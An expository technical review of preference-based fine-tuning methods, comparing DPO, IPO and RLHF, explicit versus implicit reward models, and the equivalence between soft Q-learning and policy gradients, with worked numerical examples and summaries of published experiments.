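Shi and colleagues state that their lower bound holds for any way of fitting the DPO policy. This seems too strong, because the extra term that makes DPO's task hard can be calculated from features the policy network needs anyway. A version of DPO that penalised departures from this known term, instead of departures from zero, would get the same error bound as the reward model. The result is better read as showing that a standard simplicity penalty suits a reward model, because the reward is simple, but doesn't suit a policy that has to combine the reward with predictions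 about later tokens.

### When the data leaves out some responses

The earlier dataset compared A with B but never included C, so it left the probability of C undetermined. Suppose C is a garbled response with a reference probability of 10^−20. A policy that answers C almost every time could still minimise the DPO loss, even though its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 46. In the DPO loss, the strength β only multiplies the log ratios of responses in the dataset, so the loss doesn't penalise shifting probability to C.

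The preference data doesn't determine the RLHF reward model's score for C either, but the KL penalty in the second stage limits how probable C can become. If the reward model's scores for a prompt differ by at most R, the KL-regularised optimum raises no response's probability above its reference value by a factor of more than exp(R/β), and its KL divergence from the reference is at most R/β. With R = 2 and β = 1, the probability of C stays below 10^−19 even if the reward model gives C the top score. The penalty can have this effect during training because RLHF samples from the current policy. If the policy began to produce C, the penalty on those samples would be very large.

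*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO needs a strong condition called global coverage to be sure of reaching the optimal policy. Global coverage requires the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) to stay below some fixed constant for every policy that the network can represent. A reference policy that gives every response a reasonable probability would guarantee this, but no language model does so, since most strings of tokens are gibberish. The paper also shows that a policy's implicit reward can be close to the true reward while the policy is far from the reference.

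Gopalan and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether DPO would ever return such a policy. The three-response example gives their doubt some support. Suppose the model starts from the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has one adjustable score per response, and is trained only on comparisons of A with B. DPO then raises B's score and lowers A's by the same amount. C's score doesn't change, and its probability stays at about 20%. But a language model shares its weights across all responses, so training on A and B can change C's probability in ways this small example doesn't capture.

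Global coverage isn't enough for DPO to succeed, either. In the example with Best, Middle and Worst, the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so no policy can raise a response's probability by more than a factor of three. DPO still moves probability away from the best response, because the policy network is too limited.

### When people always choose the same response

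Under the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards, people sometimes choose the worse response, but a finite dataset may contain no such choices. If each pair has just one label, one response has won every recorded comparison of that pair.

A framework from Azar and colleagues makes the consequences clear. Their ΨPO objective, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes it, is

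expected value of Ψ(probability that y beats y′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed comparison policy, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that RLHF and DPO correspond to the inverse of the logistic function, Ψ(p) = log [p/(1 − p)]. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this turns the preference probability back into a reward difference, and the objective becomes J plus a constant. The trouble is that this function has no upper limit. It is 4.6 at p = 0.99, 6.9 at p = 0.999 and infinite at p = 1.

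Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses Ψ(p) = p instead, so it maximises the policy's win rate minus the KL penalty. Its loss for a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is the average of

(log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β))².

The DPO loss always falls when the gap between the two log ratios grows, whereas IPO has a fixed target of 1/(2β) for the gap. When people disagree, some labels pull towards +1/(2β) and others towards −1/(2β), and the best gap is (2p − 1)/(2β). For A and B in the three-response example, trained on that pair alone, the ratio π(B)/π(A) comes out as follows:

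| Share of people who prefer B | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1.631 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.614 |
| 99.9% | 599 | 1.197 | 0.988 | 0.631 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 0.989 | 0.631 |

With unanimous labels, a perfectly trained DPO policy never gives A, however large β is. Azar and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the preferences and ignoring the KL penalty. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), they also showed in a small synthetic experiment that DPO can overfit when IPO does not.

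In theory, RLHF has the same problem. A reward model fitted perfectly to unanimous labels would give B an infinitely higher reward than A, and the second stage would then remove A as well. Developers normally stop fitting the reward model long before this, so the second stage works with finite rewards. DPO users can stop early too, and if both methods stop at the same reward gap with the same β, they imply the same ratio of B to A. But each method's result then depends on when its own training stopped, and the equivalence theorems don't guarantee that both stop at the same gap.

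IPO avoids infinite gaps by having a different optimum from RLHF, as the 73.1% row shows. It does not solve the coverage problem. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out that the IPO loss controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities, but not how far each probability is from its reference value. Both could fall together while the probability of a third response, absent from the data, rises.

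### Does the optimal policy have to agree with people's choices?

Yang and colleagues state that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum favours the preferred response in every pair. The earlier β = 4 example contradicts this condition. The distinction between unanimous and mixed labels explains why their proof gives a different answer.

The body of their paper says the condition is needed to substitute the optimal policy into the Bradley-Terry formula. Their appendix withdraws this and says the substitution holds regardless. It argues instead that the DPO loss always falls as the policy moves towards the preferred response, so the DPO optimum has an infinite gap and the RLHF optimum a finite one. That is true only if the preferred response wins every comparison.

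The flawed half of the proof, which is meant to show that the condition is necessary, relies on this assumption about the labels. The half that shows the condition is sufficient uses the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead.

If DPO and RLHF use the same labels, whether the optimal policy agrees with people's choices doesn't determine whether the methods give the same policy. When the label frequencies follow the Bradley-Terry model, the two methods share an optimum. With unanimous labels, DPO never settles at the finite optimum for the true reward, even when that optimum ranks the responses correctly, and neither would RLHF if it had to fit its reward model to the same labels. Yang and colleagues in effect compare DPO trained on unanimous labels with an RLHF method that already knows the true reward.

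They also find that, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, the condition fails for 45.5% of the pairs in a standard preference dataset. This failure rate may be a poor measure of the model's quality. The difference between the log-probabilities that the reference policy gives to the two responses has a standard deviation of 46.69, and differences in length and wording can easily produce a spread this large. The reward shifts the log-probability difference by only 0.20 on average. If the reference policy's ranking had nothing to do with people's preferences, we would expect a failure rate of about 50%. The average shift also corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model would mean that people chose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time. The reward scores are probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale, in which case the measured rate doesn't test the condition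 properly.

In their most informative experiment, they deliberately damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning the model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset. They then trained on the remaining, correctly labelled comparisons, using the damaged model as the reference policy. They compared DPO with their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss so the policy must favour the preferred response more strongly. An AI judge scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of user instructions, with a correction for response length.

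| Share of data used to damage the reference | Pairs that violate the condition | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

CPO does much better than DPO at every level of damage, so the margin seems useful when the reference policy is poor. The trend within DPO is less clear, because its score is slightly higher at 40% damage than at 30%, and greater damage also leaves fewer comparisons to train on.

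Yang and colleagues didn't run RLHF from the damaged reference policies, so their experiment can't show that DPO and RLHF give different policies in that case. RLHF would probably do worse too, because the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(reward/β), which preserves much of the damage unless the rewards are large compared with β.

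## Why do DPO and RLHF perform differently on the same data?

Either method can give the better policy in theory, but RLHF and other methods that train on a model's own responses usually do better in the academic, industrial and open-source comparisons that Swamy and colleagues cite. Comparing DPO with PPO changes both the loss and the training data, so Swamy and colleagues ran experiments close to the conditions of their equivalence theorem. The performance gap remained, and researchers disagree about its cause.

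### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. They first gave each model SFT on about 117,000 example summaries, then used about 93,000 human comparisons in two ways. In the first, they trained the SFT model with ordinary DPO. In the second, they fitted a reward model to the comparisons, starting from the same SFT model with one extra layer that outputs a score. The policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for training with the DPO loss.

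This is a form of online DPO in which a reward model supplies the labels, used here in place of the last stage of RLHF. Both methods used the same loss and settings, so only the training pairs differed. The experiment therefore can't show whether PPO has advantages of its own. This method is also less "online" than most RLHF, because the policy wrote all its summaries at the start of a round.

The language model GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries of 600 posts. These are the percentages of comparisons that each model won, averaged over three training runs:

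| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO beat DPO by about six points at both sizes, with the same starting model and number of gradient steps. A win rate near 50% on 600 posts has a standard error of about two points in a single run, so a six-point gap over three runs is probably real, but the order of the last two rows for the larger model may not be. GPT-4o's preferences don't seem to fully explain the gap. Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies on how well they predicted people's choices, with a KL penalty, and a round of online DPO on top of DPO improved that score too.

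The result is puzzling because online DPO used no extra human judgements. The reward model learned about people's preferences from the same comparisons that DPO used, and processing those comparisons can't add information about what people prefer.

### Samples, penalties and wider data

One possible explanation is that a model learns more from its own responses than from other text. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on those responses come from a reward model trained on the existing comparisons, so the labels add no new information. Given the reward model, one could even calculate the optimal policy without sampling. The samples are therefore unnecessary in principle, but they might still help a network that trains for a limited time.

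An earlier experiment is more informative. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran online DPO on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with labels from either an explicit reward model or the implicit reward of the DPO policy itself. Ordinary DPO gave a win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval. Two more rounds on the model's own responses raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward. Training on the model's own responses helped a little in both cases, but most of the larger gain came from ranking them with the explicit reward model.

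Another possible explanation is poor control of the KL divergence, since the DPO loss doesn't limit the probability of responses missing from the data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. But they cite experiments in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO didn't fully close the gap, and others in which methods with no reference policy did well. In their own runs from the SFT model, a gap appeared even though both methods used the same reference policy and β.

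The runs that started from the DPO policy are harder to interpret because they used that policy as the new reference. If the first round reached the optimum π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, the optimum of a second round with the same reward and β would be proportional to π_ref exp(2r/β). A single round with half the KL penalty has the same optimum, so some of the gain could come from a weaker penalty.

A third possibility is that DPO faces a harder optimisation problem. Since both methods used the same loss, Swamy and colleagues tested a refined version of this idea, that redundant examples might make a solution easier to find, as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier. They added more redundant examples by nearly tripling the number of posts used for online DPO, but the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one. However, the original batch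 may already have provided most of the benefit.

Swamy and colleagues also tested whether reward models help because they make better use of varied data. They replaced the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many policies, with pairs written by the SFT model alone and labelled by GPT-4o. On this narrower dataset, DPO won 56.8% of comparisons, online DPO starting from the SFT model won 58.8%, and online DPO starting from the DPO model won 65.2%. They emphasise the last figure, which shows that a reward model still helps when the data is narrow.

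But the advantage of online DPO from the SFT model fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because online DPO now mostly relabels the kind of summaries already in the dataset. That is a reason to take the source of the responses more seriously. When ordinary DPO also trained on the SFT model's summaries, most of its disadvantage in this comparison disappeared. However, the labels also changed, from human judgements to those of the model that later judged the results, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the responses' source.

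The last possible explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared three types of reward model: an explicit one, DPO's implicit reward, and a version of the implicit reward without a reference policy. They used each to choose the best of several sampled summaries. The explicit model gave the best results and DPO's implicit reward the worst. However, the three ranked in the same order on held-out comparisons from the training distribution, so better generalisation to unfamiliar responses may result from a difference that already exists on familiar ones.

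### A simple reward model narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the difference between checking an answer and producing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose which way to turn in every square.

The equivalence theorem assumes that training finds the best fit among the available functions. But neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both. A simple reward can have a complicated optimal policy, as Shi and colleagues also argued.

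On this account, the first stage of RLHF finds a relatively simple reward model that fits the comparisons, and the second finds the best policy for that reward. RLHF therefore only considers policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches through all the policies the network can represent. RLHF needs less data because it searches a smaller set. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF finds the maximum-likelihood policy within this set, provided that the network can represent the optimal policy for every reward in the simple class.

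The theorem doesn't show that summarisation has such a gap, so the evidence has to come from experiments. In one experiment, reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters chose the best of up to 25 summaries. The size of the reward model made almost no difference, but a larger policy wrote better summaries. This suggests that a small network is enough to judge summaries, but not to write them as well as possible.

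They also removed the gap in two ways to see whether online DPO lost its advantage. In one test, the model wrote two-word summaries, which require little planning. DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and another round of online DPO raised this only to 23.2%. The same step had added 9.6 percentage points for full-length summaries.

In the other test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden human-written one. Checking a summary requires knowing the hidden text, and anyone who knew it could copy it. DPO scored 0.354, online DPO 0.352, and a second pass of ordinary DPO 0.358.

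Both results agree with the prediction, but other explanations are possible. A reward model that isn't given the hidden text may rank summaries badly, and a bad ranking wouldn't help under any theory. For the two-word task, Swamy and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model's responses less varied. Many of the 25 summaries may have been nearly identical, in which case ranking them would have made little difference.

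The explanation also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would determine the best policy directly. Swamy and colleagues trained on various fractions of the dataset and found a steady gap of 10 to 12 points, about twice the gap in the main comparison. They infer that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the policy. That may be true, but the steady gap is weak support for an explanation that predicts it will eventually shrink with more data.

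### One network, two ways to read a reward

Another explanation starts with how each reward model calculates its score. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that explicit and implicit reward models can share a base model, dataset and loss. An explicit reward model converts the prompt and the whole response into a list of numbers called a hidden representation, h(x, y), and its score is a sum of those numbers, each multiplied by a learned weight. An implicit reward model's score is DPO's implicit reward, which depends on the probabilities of the response's tokens.

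Lin and colleagues had already found that this choice affects accuracy, meaning how often a reward model scores the preferred response higher. They trained both types on three preference datasets, using three base models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The explicit version was more accurate in 52% of experiments when tested on new examples from the same dataset. It was more accurate in over 90% when tested on other datasets, where it led by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

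### Does a good judge have to be a good writer?

Swamy and colleagues suggest that the generation-verification gap explains the lower accuracy of implicit reward models on held-out comparisons. An implicit reward model is also a policy, so it may have to learn to produce good answers before it can recognise them.

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy's implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect answers perfectly even if the policy rarely produces a correct one. Suppose we want every correct answer to get a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one. Starting from the reference policy, we can multiply the probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β) and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The implicit reward then has the required gap, but the chance of a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000.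 If the reference policy is right once in a trillion attempts, the new policy is still right less than once in 45 million.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but no known fast method finds one in every network. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes in which only the preferred one was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new pairs, the explicit reward model had an accuracy of 0.980 and the implicit one 0.993. But the implicit reward model didn't produce a single correct route when it had to write them, even for networks in its training data.

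### Why implicit rewards follow the wording

Razin and colleagues trace the usual weakness of implicit reward models to what a single training step does to other responses. For simplicity, they hold the hidden representations fixed and train only the final layer. After a step that favours y_w over y_l, the explicit reward of another response y to the same prompt changes in proportion to

h(x, y) · [h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)],

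where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The reward rises if y has a representation more like that of the preferred response. Since these representations partly capture meaning, a paraphrase can benefit even if it shares no words with y_w.

For an implicit reward, the corresponding formula compares every token of y with every token of the two training responses. Where tokens match, the training step moves y's reward in the expected direction, but different tokens can reverse this effect, especially if each would have been a likely substitute for the other.

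A one-word answer shows why. Suppose a policy answers a question with "Yes" 40% of the time, "Sure" 40%, "No" 10% and "Nope" 10%. If we train it to prefer "Yes" to "No" and each answer has its own adjustable score, the first small step changes the log-probabilities in these proportions:

| Answer | Yes | Sure | No | Nope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability | +0.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.3 |

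"Sure" loses exactly as much as "Nope", even though it means the same as "Yes", because all the answers share the same total probability. The implicit reward still doesn't distinguish "Sure" from "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove that this persists throughout training when the representations are fixed and every training response is a single token. The implicit reward model's accuracy stays at 50% on responses made of unseen tokens. An explicit reward model can do better if its representations place "Sure" near "Yes".

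With longer responses, the accuracy of implicit reward models can fall below 50%. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. They trained four small models on these, this time adjusting all the weights. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit ones were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

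### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

A test with eight handwritten responses is extreme, so Razin and colleagues also trained six models with 1 to 8 billion weights on ordinary preference data. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of general conversations, and RewardMATH, a dataset of solutions to maths problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. The average accuracies were:

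| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New examples from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New examples from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Conversations and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

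The RewardMATH results fit the theory well. The two types of reward model are equally accurate on familiar examples, but the implicit type's accuracy falls almost to chance on maths problems from another source. However, the second benchmark may differ from the first in more than wording.

The UltraFeedback results are less clear. The explicit version is more accurate on paraphrases and translations, but it loses more accuracy when the wording changes, 8.7 points against 4.4 for the implicit version. Most of the implicit version's disadvantage already appears on ordinary test examples. Razin and colleagues argue that new examples from the same dataset also express familiar ideas in different words, so they count as a mild change of wording. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any new response would then count as a change of wording.

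Lin and colleagues found a much smaller difference on new UltraFeedback examples. The explicit reward model was ahead by 2.7 points when both types were built on Gemma-2B and by 2.6 on Gemma-7B, and the two were tied on Mistral-7B. The two groups used different base models, which may partly explain why their results differ. Lin and colleagues also tuned the training settings separately for each type of reward model and trained the implicit one for twice as long.

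The two papers also report conflicting results on new subjects. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, implicit reward models trained on UltraFeedback did better than explicit ones on maths and code. But when Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% on the reasoning questions of a reward model benchmark and the implicit model scored 71.7%. With a different training dataset, the implicit model scored 73.6% and the explicit model 62.0%. Neither type seems to be reliably better when the subject changes.

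Razin and colleagues also tested reward models built by asking the language model whether a response is good and using the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward. These behaved like explicit reward models. Token probabilities can therefore provide a robust reward, as long as they aren't the probabilities of the response's own words.

### Which explanation fits the summarisation results?

The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment refutes the idea that an implicit reward model must learn to produce correct answers before it can recognise them. The implicit model did slightly better than the explicit one, even though the task has a large generation-verification gap. This undermines Swamy and colleagues' explanation of why implicit reward models are less accurate.

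It does not refute their explanation of the difference between *policies*. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps may affect how well DPO and RLHF models write, even if they don't explain how accurately the reward models rank responses.

In the Hamiltonian-cycle task, a policy can rank finished routes almost perfectly, which is all the accuracy figures measure, and still be far from optimal. A failed route must contain at least one step between unconnected points, so a network can rank routes well without any planning by giving that step a low probability. The optimal policy also has to avoid early steps that lead to dead ends.

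RLHF could also fail to find correct routes, so their absence isn't evidence against DPO in particular. The policy in Razin and colleagues' proof is the KL-regularised optimum for a reward of δ for correct answers and 0 for the rest. RLHF with a perfect reward model and the same β would end at the same policy, which would almost never find a cycle if the reference policy almost never did.

Sensitivity to wording may also explain the summarisation results. In online DPO, the policy writes new summaries in its own words, and an explicit reward model may rank these more accurately than the implicit reward that DPO learned. This fits the extra gain from explicit labels in Lin and colleagues' experiment. It would also explain the ROUGE-L result, because a reward model that is less sensitive to wording has less of an advantage when the reward is based on exact words.

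The results for two-word summaries fit this explanation less well. The proof that implicit rewards fail on unseen words applies to very short responses, so an explicit reward model should keep its advantage when summaries are only two words long. But the gain from online DPO almost disappeared, as Swamy and colleagues had predicted. However, if the 25 samples were nearly identical, the gain would have disappeared under either explanation. Measuring the accuracy of both types of reward model on two-word summaries, with more varied samples, would help distinguish the two explanations.

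## Is soft Q-learning a policy gradient method?

DPO and RLHF can share an optimum, but their updates differ from the first step. Soft Q-learning and policy gradients are more closely equivalent because, under certain conditions, they make the same average update from any given weights, even though they look like different kinds of agent.

Q-learning is a value method. For each action in each state, it learns a Q-value, which estimates the total future reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. The agent then picks the action with the highest Q-value, as a chess program might score every legal move and play the best one. A policy gradient method, in its simplest form, doesn't learn Q-values. It tries actions and makes the ones that turn out well more likely. Q-learning seems to choose actions by predicting their consequences, while a policy gradient method seems to acquire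 habits.

Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017) explain in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* that value methods can learn from any recorded experience, including an expert's, but are often unstable with neural networks. Policy gradient methods are more stable, but they need fresh samples from the current policy and their gradient estimates are noisy.

Q-learning often works well even though its estimates are very inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues suggest that this may be because its updates are equivalent to policy gradient updates. They prove the equivalence for *soft* Q-learning, which includes a KL penalty and chooses actions at random, favouring those with high estimates.

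### From squared error to policy gradient

Consider a single decision. The agent has an estimate q(a) of the reward for each action a, and it follows the policy that would be best if its estimates were right. This is the KL-regularised optimum with q in place of the reward:

π(a) = π_ref(a) exp(q(a)/β) / Z.

Let v = β log Z. This is the state value, the highest J that the agent could achieve if its estimates were correct. Taking logarithms gives

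q(a) = v + β log [π(a)/π_ref(a)].

DPO relies on the same rearrangement. Here it lets us rewrite the Q-learning update, which comes from minimising the average of ½(q(a) − r)², where r is the reward the agent received. The gradient of this loss is the average of (q(a) − r) ∇q(a). Since ∇q(a) = ∇v + β ∇log π(a), it splits into two parts:

∇L = β × average of (q(a) − r) ∇log π(a) + average of (q(a) − r) × ∇v.

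Now suppose the actions come from π itself. If we replace q(a) in the first part with v plus the log-ratio term, v drops out as a baseline would, because ∇log π(a) averages to zero under π. The reward term gives minus the gradient of expected reward, and the log-ratio term gives β times the gradient of the KL divergence. Together they make −β ∇J(π).

In the second part, q(a) averages to v + β KL(π ‖ π_ref), so the average error is v − J(π). The whole gradient is therefore

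∇L = −β ∇J(π) + (v − J(π)) ∇v.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the first term raises J, as a policy gradient method does, and the second moves v towards the J that the policy achieves. Methods that train a policy together with a value estimate are called actor-critic methods. Soft Q-learning is therefore an actor-critic method in which the same Q-values determine both the policy and the value estimate.

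### Checking one update

Suppose that actions A and B have rewards of 0 and 1, each has a reference probability of 0.5, and β is 0.5. The current estimates are q(A) = 0.549 and q(B) = 0, so the agent wrongly favours A and chooses it 75% of the time. Then v is 0.347 and J(π) is 0.185. The gradients are:

| | q(A) | q(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient part, −β ∇J(π) | 0.2905 | −0.2905 |
| Value error part, (v − J(π)) ∇v | 0.1215 | 0.0405 |
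| Sum of the two parts | 0.4120 | −0.2500 |
| Squared-error gradient, computed directly | 0.4120 | −0.2500 |

The last two rows match, so gradient descent lowers the estimate for A and raises the one for B by the same amounts under either description.

Levine explains that the value error part is needed because adding the same number to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the policy, so the policy gradient alone can't determine that number. Fitting the state value determines it and, in this example, also affects the policy. A is three times as likely as B, so fitting the value lowers q(A) three times as fast as q(B), which accounts for about 12% of the change in the gap between them. A policy gradient method without the value error part would therefore change the policy by a different amount.

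The match also holds only for the expected gradient, not for the update on each sample. If the agent samples B, the soft Q-learning gradient is 0 for q(A) and −1 for q(B). An actor-critic update on the same sample, with v as its baseline, has a gradient of 0.103 for q(A) and −0.691 for q(B).

### When the match breaks down

The derivation fixes the weight of the value error relative to the policy gradient at 1/β. With β = 0.01, a typical setting for video games, this weight is 100, whereas Schulman and colleagues found that 0.5 works well in ordinary actor-critic training.

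The actions must also come from the policy that the current Q-values imply. Suppose the agent in the example learns from old data in which A and B are equally common. The squared-error gradient becomes 0.275 for q(A) and −0.5 for q(B), which no longer matches the policy gradient. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the two gradients differ only by a factor on each sample, the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. Here the factor is 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, and multiplying by it restores the original gradient.

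Training on old data doesn't necessarily change the final result. If the Q-function can represent the true rewards and every action appears in the data, correct estimates minimise the squared error, however often each action appears. These frequencies matter when the model is restricted. For example, the first section's model had to give responses A and B equal probability. Soft Q-learning on that model's own samples would give C a probability of 0.536, the same as maximising J. With unlimited samples from the reference policy, it would give C a probability of 0.552.

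This condition rarely holds exactly when developers train language models to use tools. As Zhang points out, an episode can last minutes, so the machines that generate episodes often run an older version of the model than the one in training. Even with identical weights, the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

The third requirement is the KL penalty. *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q* (Richemond and Maginnis, 2017) notes that as β approaches zero, v approaches the highest Q-value and soft Q-learning becomes ordinary Q-learning. At β = 0 the policy always takes the action with the highest estimate, so a small change in the estimates usually doesn't change the policy, and there is no useful policy gradient to compare.

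Exploration also becomes a problem well before β reaches zero. With β = 0.05, the agent in the example would choose B only about once in 59,000 attempts, so it would take a very long time to discover that B is better. Ordinary Q-learning programs usually deal with this by taking some actions at random, but then the data no longer comes from the policy that the Q-values imply.

### Longer tasks and Atari games

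In a task with many steps, the Q-value of an action covers the immediate reward and all later rewards, minus later KL penalties. In each state, it still equals the state value plus β times a log ratio. The agent updates before it has observed all the later rewards, so its target is the rewards and penalties over the next n steps plus its value estimate for the state it reaches.

Schulman and colleagues treat this target as fixed and repeat the substitution. The gradient again splits into a policy gradient and a value error. The policy gradient now weights each action by an estimate of its advantage, which is its Q-value minus the state value. When n is greater than 1, the later actions in the target must also come from the current policy, or the target measures the consequences of a different policy.

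The policy gradient that matches soft Q-learning includes future KL penalties as well as the current one. Many actor-critic programs include only the penalty for the current state. Levine notes that these programs optimise a different objective, since they don't reward the policy for reaching states where later penalties will be small.

Schulman and colleagues tested on Atari games whether the equivalence holds when updates are noisy. They replaced the update in A2C, a standard actor-critic method, with the soft Q-learning update and left everything else unchanged. The theoretical weight of 100 on the value error made both methods unstable, so they rescaled the two parts of the Q-learning gradient to match A2C's usual weight of 0.5. Averaged over three runs per game, the learning curves were almost identical in most games. The Q-learning version also trained stably without two common aids,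 a slowly updated copy of the Q-function for computing targets and a schedule of random actions.

The sampling differences between the methods therefore seem to matter little in these games. But the rescaled method no longer follows the gradient of the squared error, so the experiment doesn't show that a normal Q-learning program would behave like A2C.

Another of their experiments shows that adding a constant to the reward can change the result of such comparisons. They changed one line of an ordinary Q-learning program to make it soft. They tested two versions of this change, which differed only by a constant reward at every step. One seemed slightly better than ordinary Q-learning and the other was worse. A positive constant encourages the agent to prolong the game, so the apparent benefit may have come from the constant.

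Schulman and colleagues also found that fitting the Q-values by least squares can give a step of natural policy gradient, the variant introduced in the first section. This happens when the Q-values move only a small fraction of the way towards their targets in each round and the state values stay fixed.

### Earlier results and path consistency

Two earlier papers had found parts of this connection. In *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (2016), O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues studied the point where a policy trained by policy gradient with an entropy bonus stops changing. If the policy has a separate parameter for every state and action, its log-probabilities at that point equal the advantages divided by the strength of the bonus, up to a constant for each state. One can therefore estimate Q-values from the policy.

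O'Donoghue and colleagues used this to let a policy gradient method learn from stored experience, by applying Q-learning updates to the Q-values implied by its policy. The combined method did better than both an actor-critic method and Q-learning on the full set of Atari games. They also showed that a slightly modified value-based method makes the same updates as an actor-critic method. Schulman and colleagues regard this comparison as informal and approximate. Their own derivation works for any network that outputs Q-values.

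Nachum and colleagues instead looked for a relation that holds for any data. In a task without randomness or discounting of later rewards, the optimal policy and state values satisfy

V(s) − V(s′) = r(s, a) − β log [π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]

for every action a, where s′ is the state it leads to. (They use an entropy bonus. This is the version with a KL penalty.) If we add up the equations along a sequence of actions, the intermediate state values cancel. The value at the start minus the value at the end must equal the total reward minus β times the sum of the log ratios. Nachum and colleagues call this path consistency. It holds even for a sequence of terrible actions, provided that π and V are optimal. Conversely, a policy and value function that satisfy the one-step equation for every state and action must be optimal.

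Their algorithm, path consistency learning, adjusts the policy and the state values to reduce the squared violation of this equation. Since the equation applies to every sequence, the algorithm can use old data without correcting for which policy produced it. With one-step sequences and a single model for both policy and values, it becomes a form of soft Q-learning. If it uses no old data, it becomes a slight variation of A2C as β approaches zero.

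When trained on old data, path consistency learning has the same optimum as the policy gradient method, but its updates generally differ. Its squared error is also biased when actions have random outcomes, a problem Q-learning shares. Plain text generation avoids this problem because the chosen token fully determines the next state.

### Token log ratios as advantages

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO again at the level of tokens. If the reward comes only at the end of a response, then by the one-step equation, β times the log ratio of any earlier token equals V(s′) − V(s), the change in state value that the token causes. At the optimum, the log ratios that DPO sums to get its implicit reward are therefore the advantages of the individual tokens, once scaled by β.

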